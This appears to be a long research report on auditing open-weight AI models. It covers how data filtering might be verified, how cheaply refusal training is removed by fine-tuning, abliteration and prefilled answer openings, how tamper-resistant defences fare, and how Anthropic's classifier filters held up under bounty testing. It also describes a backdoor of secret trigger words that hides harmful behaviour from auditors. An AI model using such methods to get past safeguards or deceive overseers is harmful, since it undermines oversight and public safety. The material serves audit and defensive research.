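OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the fine-tuning method: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR (2025) reports receiving an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers.

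None of this material was pretraining data. OpenAI restricted the reviewers' recommendations to additional tests and ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had included mitigations, which would have covered the filter. The reviewers could therefore improve OpenAI's estimate of what the finished model could do, but they could not confirm the filtering claim.

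Reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight in its own table.

Some of the changes were substantial. After METR asked for checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version because the original had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also added training data on faulty protocols, built a new test from unpublished protocols, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

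OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted all tests rerun with a set-up that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from it.
- Reviewers wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal.
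- Reviewers wanted to know how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse the mild questions in most of these tests anyway.

METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so an outsider who repeated every test would still not know what score counts as High.

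METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it says its conclusions did not change.

### Testing the model's knowledge

Outsiders can use the weights to repeat much of the worst-case study, at least on a smaller scale, but it is harder for them to find out whether OpenAI filtered the training data.

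An outsider can test the filter by quizzing the model on dangerous biology. The released version scores about zero on Gryphon Free Response only because it refuses to answer, so the outsider has to train away the refusals first. OpenAI found that versions without refusals could put together information on all five stages of making a biological weapon. But those versions could browse the web, so their success doesn't prove that the filter failed.

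Even with browsing switched off, a low score wouldn't prove that OpenAI filtered the training data, because the models also do poorly on ordinary facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b gets 17 percent right and gpt-oss-20b gets 7 percent, compared with 23 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes this to size, since smaller models know fewer facts. An outsider could try to allow for that by comparing the model's knowledge of virology with its knowledge of harmless biology. An unusually large gap would suggest filtering, though the halved biology datasets might also have caused it. A high score wouldn't rule out filtering, because the filter might have missed documents or the model might have worked out the answers from harmless text.

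An outsider would learn more from relearning speed, which *Deep Ignorance* used to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Most safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. If gpt-oss took much longer to relearn virology, the knowledge was probably missing, though filtering is only one possible reason.

OpenAI has not released an unfiltered version for comparison. Baselines from other models are a poor substitute because Rathi and Radford found that the share of training needed for recovery changes with model size. Training an unfiltered gpt-oss-120b would take about 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or $8.4 million at $4 an hour, and an outsider would still need OpenAI's data.

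### Membership inference

Another approach is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. This can work because models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't. An auditor could give gpt-oss a collection of papers on dangerous viruses and check whether it predicts them unusually well.

Researchers often measure these tests by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried one of the strongest methods on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The method beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. If the scores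 of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 5 percent of unseen texts will catch only about 18 percent of seen ones. The method also requires training many reference models for comparison, which few auditors could afford for a model the size of gpt-oss.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for weak results like these. A model trained in a single pass over an enormous dataset may retain little trace of any one text. Much of the text in the dataset also closely resembles text outside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

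Some earlier successes at detecting training texts were probably not real. To test a method, researchers need texts from inside and outside the training data, and many picked the outside texts afterwards, often from a later date. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six such datasets with a simple classifier that used only the words in each text, not the model. They found strong differences between the two groups in all six, so a method could score well by recognizing newer topics. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) avoids this by drawing both groups at random from the Pile, a public training dataset. One method's AUC then varied between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on the draw.

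The objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) applies even to better methods. To know how often a test gives a false positive, an auditor needs texts that could just as easily have been in the training data but certainly were not. Outsiders usually cannot get such texts once the model has been trained, so they cannot tell how strong the evidence from a positive result is.

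The best case for membership inference is *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), which found that the method does work on language models when the tester combines many documents. Averaging over 100 independent texts makes the gap between texts the model was trained on and texts it wasn't ten times as large relative to the noise. An auditor checking a filter would have thousands of papers to combine.

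But averaging only reduces random noise. It doesn't remove systematic differences between the suspect papers and the comparison texts, and a filter creates such a difference because the texts it removes cover different subjects from the texts it lets through. The auditor would also be trying to show that the papers were absent, and a test that finds no trace of them may be too weak to detect them. Even a reliable result would only show whether the model was trained on those papers, not whether it learned the same virology from a textbook or a forum post.

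### Proving what a model trained on

All of these tests are attempts to reconstruct the training data from the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) instead proposes that developers keep records during training so that a verifier can check them later, an approach it calls proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

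The verifier could repeat the entire training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all developers put together. Choi and colleagues instead combine several checks that need less computing power.

The most direct check is to retrain a short segment of the training run. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer reported for that segment, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

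A cheaper check relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. Let *L*(*d*, *W*) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights *W* predicts a text *d*. The memorization score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on texts held out of training − *L*(*d*, *W*).

On average, the score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, and then it falls. If the score for the reported data does not peak at the expected checkpoint, the developer probably did not train on that data at that point.

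Finally, the developer has to derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the dataset. Changing a single character of the dataset then reshuffles the data, which should prevent a developer from later inventing a harmless dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

With a 1 percent sample of the data, the new checks add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. At that rate, checking gpt-oss-120b would take about 27,000 H100-hours, or about $110,000, not counting any retraining of segments. OpenAI could afford that, and a regulator probably could too.

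The protocol is weakest at detecting small amounts of undeclared data, which is what a filter audit most needs to detect. A dishonest developer would hand over the clean dataset and leave out the dangerous papers it had also used. The memorization check can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the missing papers. Retraining can detect it, and in an experiment with GPT-2 it exposed undeclared computer code that made up 5 percent of one segment. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. The tampering runs in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, which is at most 0.03 percent of a dataset like gpt-oss's, which has a trillion tokens or more.

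The protocol also does not work for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily after pretraining. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and sees the developer's secrets, although Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer also has to fix the data order before training starts, so the full protocol works on a finished model only if the developer planned for it.

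Proof-of-training-data would at least make the filter less important, because auditors who know they have the real dataset can search it for dangerous material themselves. An evaluator could do this on the developer's premises without taking a copy away.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has described a filter in much more detail than OpenAI has, though for an experiment and not for a named product. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced accuracy above chance by 33 percent, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on a test where guessing scores 25. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment is weak evidence about how a filter would affect a much more capable model. They also left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

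Chen and colleagues' comparison of six classifiers is more useful to an auditor. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on labelled examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When they used it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their model-written labelled examples were too unlike real web pages. So even if OpenAI published an accuracy score for its filter, outsiders would still need to see the filter's effect on a trained model.

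Most companies publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of the drop may be due to new questions and newly added companies. Training data was among the least disclosed topics. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gives the company zero on all three questions about how it processes data, and zero on whether any outsider has direct access to the data. OpenAI's statement that its pipeline includes "rigorous filtering" did not earn a point. A list of all the processing steps would have been enough for one of the three questions.

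Releasing a model's weights has not made its training data much less secret. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the full data recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Laws in California and the European Union now require summaries of what training datasets contain, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices and standards behind the data remain hidden.

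EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to copyright and competition. Those may be good reasons to keep a dataset private, but a developer could still report what share of documents it removed, or train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and let outsiders test both.

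## Refusal training in open-weight chat models and what it costs to remove

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most open-weight models, but they can send the models harmful requests, count the refusals, and then retrain the models to see how long the refusals last. The public record on refusal training is therefore longer than the one on data filtering. Researchers began publishing the cost of removing refusal training from well-known chat models in 2023 and have since done the same for newer ones.

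### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text on any subject. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Meta's Llama 2. Asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, the version without safety training wrote one, while the finished chat model declined.

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three steps that lead from one version to the other. Meta first collected adversarial prompts with safe answers and trained the model to imitate the answers. It then trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers for safety, and used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high-scoring answers. Finally, Meta added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to prompts, collected the model's safer answers, and trained it to give them without the instruction. Gade and colleagues note that Meta hired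 more than 350 people for the first step alone.

All three steps change how the model answers a harmful request. None rewards the model for forgetting how to write a scam email, so it can score well just by learning when to decline. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes two studies of the insides of models that are consistent with this. In one, a common training method left a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. In the other, safety training changed the weights only minimally, so that unsafe requests produced little response in part of the network. Further training can therefore bring the ability back into use.

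### What removal has cost

Very little further training can undo a chat model's refusal training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Ten harmful training examples and five updates to the weights were enough to make Llama 2-Chat 7B answer half of the instructions harmfully. Refusal training was even easier to undo in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. The team had no access to its weights, so they used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop them.

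Refusal training was no harder to remove from larger models. Gade and colleagues removed it from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Each project cost less than $200. The 70-billion-parameter model kept its general abilities, scoring 63 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 62 percent before.

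Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a much larger and more recent model. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a newsletter summary of an independent evaluation, its abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One tester removed most of its refusals in about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core capabilities.

| Model | Reported cost | What the testers counted | Before | After |
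|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 examples | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100 examples | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | Refusals | 99.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Refusals | 95% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 of computing | Refusals | 100% | 5% |

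The rows are not strictly comparable. A model can stop refusing without giving useful help, so a fall in refusals may overstate the rise in harmful answers. The 13-billion-parameter figures are also crude, because they come from searching the answers to 520 prompts for phrases such as "I cannot". Of those prompts, 24 were slight variations on how to build a bomb. Gade and colleagues therefore wrote a second test of 783 prompts and hired people to judge the answers. Their altered model complied with about 99.5 percent of requests in most categories and 90 percent of requests for hate speech.

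Counting refusals by searching for set phrases can be very inaccurate on altered models. Young mentions a practitioner's informal test in which the phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a language model judging the same answers found more than 33. An auditor reading a removal study should first check how refusals were identified.

Removing refusals also doesn't make a model more skilled. In one experiment that Young cites, removing them raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The potential harm from removal depends mostly on the model's existing abilities.

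The price of removing refusals has fallen quickly for models of a given size. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost at under 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter one, using standard methods. It estimates that removal took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and minutes in 2024. By comparison, pretraining Llama 2 13B cost about $553,000 in computing at the prices Gade and colleagues used, more than 2,700 times what they spent to remove its refusals.

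Most users would pay less than even these prices, because only the first person has to remove the refusal training. *Badllama 3* notes that the modification fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Many altered models are also available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The developer can do little about this. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

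### Are newer models harder to change?

The developer of an open-source tool for removing refusals has reported that an established form of abliteration increasingly fails on the latest models. Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to suppress refusals, without the usual fine-tuning. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo or Mistral Small families. Young gave every method the same limited number of tries, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused.

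The newer releases kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors with the established kind of method, and between 26 points less and 34 points more with the tool developer's own newer method. Only one increase, in the OLMo pair, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Newer Gemma models kept more refusals on requests for malicious code but fewer on the public test sets.

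Young's experiment is decent evidence against a general trend towards refusals that are harder to remove. It is weaker evidence about how hard any one model is to change, because an attacker could keep trying beyond the study's budget. Young also ran the newer method only once per model for the main comparison, and nobody has checked the automatic judge against human ratings on edited models.

When a model's refusals are easy to bypass with jailbreaks, attackers may not need to change its weights, and the cost of removing the refusals hardly matters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested jailbreaks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

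### Why so little training undoes so much

One explanation for why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals is that it only has to change how answers begin. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An opening such as "I'm sorry, but" is most likely to be followed by a refusal, and the first line of a recipe by the rest of the recipe. In 2024 Qi and another group of colleagues argued that refusals depend largely on these opening words and called for safety training that also shapes later parts of the answer.

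A FAR.AI test from November 2026 supports this. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent when they supplied the opening of the answer. More than two years after Qi's group described the problem, Moonshot had evidently trained the model to refuse at the start of an answer but not to stop once it had begun to help.

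The other explanation concerns the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different regions, and the line from the average harmless point to the average harmful one gives a direction. As Young recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, across 13 chat models, that this direction controls refusal. Pushing the activations along it made models refuse, and suppressing it made them stop refusing, with most other behavior intact. This would explain why a small edit can remove refusals that took months of safety training to produce.

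The two explanations are compatible. The internal direction could be what makes a model open with an apology, in which case fine-tuning and abliteration would disrupt the same mechanism at different points. Young cites a result that suggests this. Abliteration removed at most 10 percent of refusals in models trained on longer refusals, which spread the refusal over more of the answer, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models.

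*Fool's Gold* (2026) summarizes later studies of newer models in which refusal takes up several dimensions rather than one, with separate components for different categories of request. Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model that no longer refuses can still represent a request as harmful.

But these dimensions may not be independent safeguards. Young cites research that found distinct refusal directions with nearly the same effect when used to steer a model. In Llama 3 8B, one direction had most of the effect on refusal, and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it. Another group trained a 7-billion-parameter model against attacks and found that refusal had moved to an earlier layer but was still simple. One direction therefore seems to be a good approximation of how many models refuse, but not a full description,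 so a defence that protects only that direction could give a false sense of security.

### Training refusals to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to build refusals that survive changes to the weights. A common approach is to simulate an attack during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Among the reported results Young lists, training Llama 3 8B this way against suppression of the refusal direction cut that attack's success rate from 53 to 10 percent. Another defence on Young's list plants decoy directions so that an attacker removes the wrong one. It cut the success rate on a similar model from 88.7 to 18 percent.

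These defences have mostly done worse when other people tested them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They searched 40 settings for each attack on each model and discarded results where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test. For every model, defended or not, at least one attack raised the harmful compliance score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the defended models using the weights their designers had released, so a faulty reconstruction of the defences can't explain the result.

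Hossain and colleagues also cite a literature review, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers measure several hundred for the best ones. The likely reason is that designers choose the attacks they test against, and small changes to an attack can reverse the outcome. Young reports that defences built against fine-tuning did little against a different method, abliteration, which succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time when the attacker kept the best of 96 tries, compared with 99 percent on a model with no defence. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* resisted attack for longer than any of these, though their safeguard was a lack of knowledge rather than a habit of refusing.

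TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, is a partial exception. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a version meant to stop attackers from restoring biology knowledge that had been removed from a model. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score on dangerous biology by more than 10 points. However, its conversation score had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to write fluently, which left it of little use to anyone. Che and colleagues used their own implementation, so TAR's designers might have achieved better results. The wider study also included TAR-v2, the designers' second public version.

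An attacker with open weights can try 96 times in private, with little consequence for failing and no risk of having an account closed, and can share a single success with everybody. Designers can reasonably say that the best of 96 tries is a harsh standard, and that a defence is worthwhile if it makes an attack harder or more expensive, but this argument is better suited to systems where each failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. With open weights, raising the cost from $2 to $200 would deter casual users only until someone posts the result.

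The developer of a closed model has more options, because it controls the fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behavior into the 100 harmful ones, the share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23 percent instead of 91.8, still far above the original 1.8 percent. Filters on customers' training data protect less well. The team wrote ten training examples with no openly harmful content. None of the filters they tried flagged these examples, and training on them raised the share of harmful answers to 87.3 percent.

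*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals. It also assumes that removal leaves the content of a model's answers open to change, so a developer can prepare the model to give false answers to whoever tampers with it. Young describes a defence of this type that falsified most answers to hazardous requests. This could work against people who can't check the answers, but it would also complicate an audit, because someone who removed the refusals to measure the model's knowledge might conclude that it has very little.

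### Removal as a test

Auditors remove refusals to measure what a model can do without them, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The effort this takes is also informative. O'Brien and colleagues note that several earlier papers treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Che and colleagues make a broader case for tampering tests, which also covers closed models. Tests that only change a model's inputs can miss its worst behavior. Engineers deal with a similar problem by testing structures under heavier loads than they expect in use. Tampering can serve as the heavier load for a language model, because an attacker who can change the weights has more power than one who can only write prompts. Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention tampering tests.

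For their main experiment, Che and colleagues took Llama 3 8B and applied eight methods for erasing knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added TAR-v2, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in eleven ways, five of which changed only the input and six of which changed the activations or weights.

Before the erasure, the model scored 70 percent on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25. Afterwards, the best version from each method except TAR scored between 24 and 32 percent. The strongest input attack raised these scores to between 27 and 39 percent, which might have persuaded an auditor that most of the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised them to between 57 and 71 percent. None of the fine-tuning attacks needed more than 16 updates or 128 examples.

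The tampering results also helped predict how well the models would resist prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Milder changes, such as small disturbances to the activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, were less powerful, but their success tended to rise and fall with that of the input attacks. When the team combined several attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, adding tampering attacks to the input attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

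The 65 models all derive from one model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The evidence on refusals is even more limited. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on only nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, and all the safety training methods were vulnerable to tampering. With so few models, they found no clear evidence that the success of tampering correlated with the success of ordinary jailbreaks, though it did correlate well with the success of a private attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several messages.

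For a closed model, a tampering test is most informative when the model passes, because refusals that survive strong fine-tuning will probably survive jailbreaks too. An auditor learns little about jailbreaks from a failure, since practically every model tested so far has failed. Auditors would do better to report how many examples, updates and dollars it took to remove the refusals than to give a pass or fail.

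Auditors should also report how much tampering damages the model. Hossain and colleagues found that when they ignored general ability, some attacks produced models that looked very harmful by the usual score but had lost much of their competence. An auditor who counted those models would overstate the danger.

### Checking refusals with and without the weights

Anyone can check whether a chat model refuses harmful requests by sending it a few. Open weights make it easier to tell where the refusals come from, because auditors can run the model on their own computers, with no account restrictions and no classifier unless they add one. If the model still refuses without a restrictive system prompt, the refusals come from the weights.

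Black-box testing is also a good way to measure a safeguard's strength, provided that the testers attack the model. FAR.AI found the weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro by controlling the text the model received. A tester who sent only direct requests would have reported 99.7 percent safe behavior and missed the weakness.

Many people use a version of a model that someone else has fine-tuned, so testing the original public file doesn't establish which harmful requests their version will refuse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions that isn't designed to weaken safeguards. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. A company that fine-tunes a well-tested model to build a homework helper therefore needs to test its own version rather than rely on the original results.

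Auditors can't measure how durable refusal training is through black-box testing, but they don't always need the full weights. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment used only a fine-tuning service. However, such a service limits auditors to the methods the developer permits, so they couldn't try abliteration, for example.

Someone who has altered a model can also make it look safe to outside testers. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained three secret words. The altered model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of test instructions without the words, not far above the original model's 1.8 percent, and to 63.3 percent of the same instructions with the words added. An auditor who didn't know the words would probably have passed it.

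## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters that run beside the model

A developer that keeps its weights private can back up refusal training with classifiers that run at inference time. Anthropic has described two generations of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in detail. It uses them mainly to stop people from getting help with biological weapons.

### From a written list to a filter

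The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the permitted topics, the filter would block far too many harmless questions.

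A helpful-only model then writes questions for each category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team expands this set by paraphrasing the examples, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless text from contractors. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting real ones first.

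The team uses the examples to fine-tune two language models, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and learns to block harmful requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier could not read a coded answer. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps any text that has already appeared, so a late stop can leave them with part of a harmful answer.

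### The first bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of expected details was at least half the score of answers from a model without safeguards. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

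None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, though many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filter. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a bug in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a classifier failure, but the distinction hardly matters to an auditor, since a real user would have received the text.

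The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The team then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the study, reports that 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The clean bounty result came from the prototype, not from this version with the low refusal rate.

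In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, again limited to chemical weapons. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, none before the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of prompts from the bounty against models with different safeguards. About 16 percent of the prompts succeeded against a helpful-only model, and 14 percent against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. The classifiers in the serving system therefore provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants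 had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filter.

### The 2026 successor

Later attackers got past the first design by disguising requests or answers, so a classifier that saw only one side of the conversation missed the harm. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one of these attacks and 49 percent under another. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

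Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but the filter took 50 percent more compute to run. To reduce that, the team put a check that uses less compute in front of it. This first check passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier and refuses nothing by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

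In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* is the list of activations at the current token, *W* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

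Training the probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to judge a conversation while it is still going on. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, a simple training method would teach the probe to give their harmless opening a 50 percent chance of being harmful. The team's method instead gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It barely penalizes a low score during a harmless opening, but heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless conversation. The team also averages the scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger the filter.

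The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter that reviews research, Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design the same month.

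Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 percent. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it describes as an 87 percent drop from the first generation's 0.38 percent. That figure overstates the improvement, which is closer to a third, because the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic when the team rebuilt it for comparison. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

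| System | Effort by testers | Universal jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, first bounty | About 4,720 hours | 0 | About 44% |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | 1 | – |
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 queries | 0 | 0.036% |
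| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 | 0.050% |

### What a bounty measures

Bounty hunters do not pick their attempts at random, so the 3/*n* bound does not apply and these results are not failure rates. A bounty measures how much effort an attack takes under particular rules on a particular date. The four universal jailbreaks against the rebuilt older design took an average of 27 hours to find, by their finders' own estimates. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

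The evidence that the final system is stronger than the older design is fairly weak. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in the older design and one in the final system, but they made far fewer attempts on the final system, 198,000 in all. If the two were equally easy to break, testers making that many attempts would find one vulnerability or none about 12 percent of the time. That calculation also treats the attempts as independent, which they were not.

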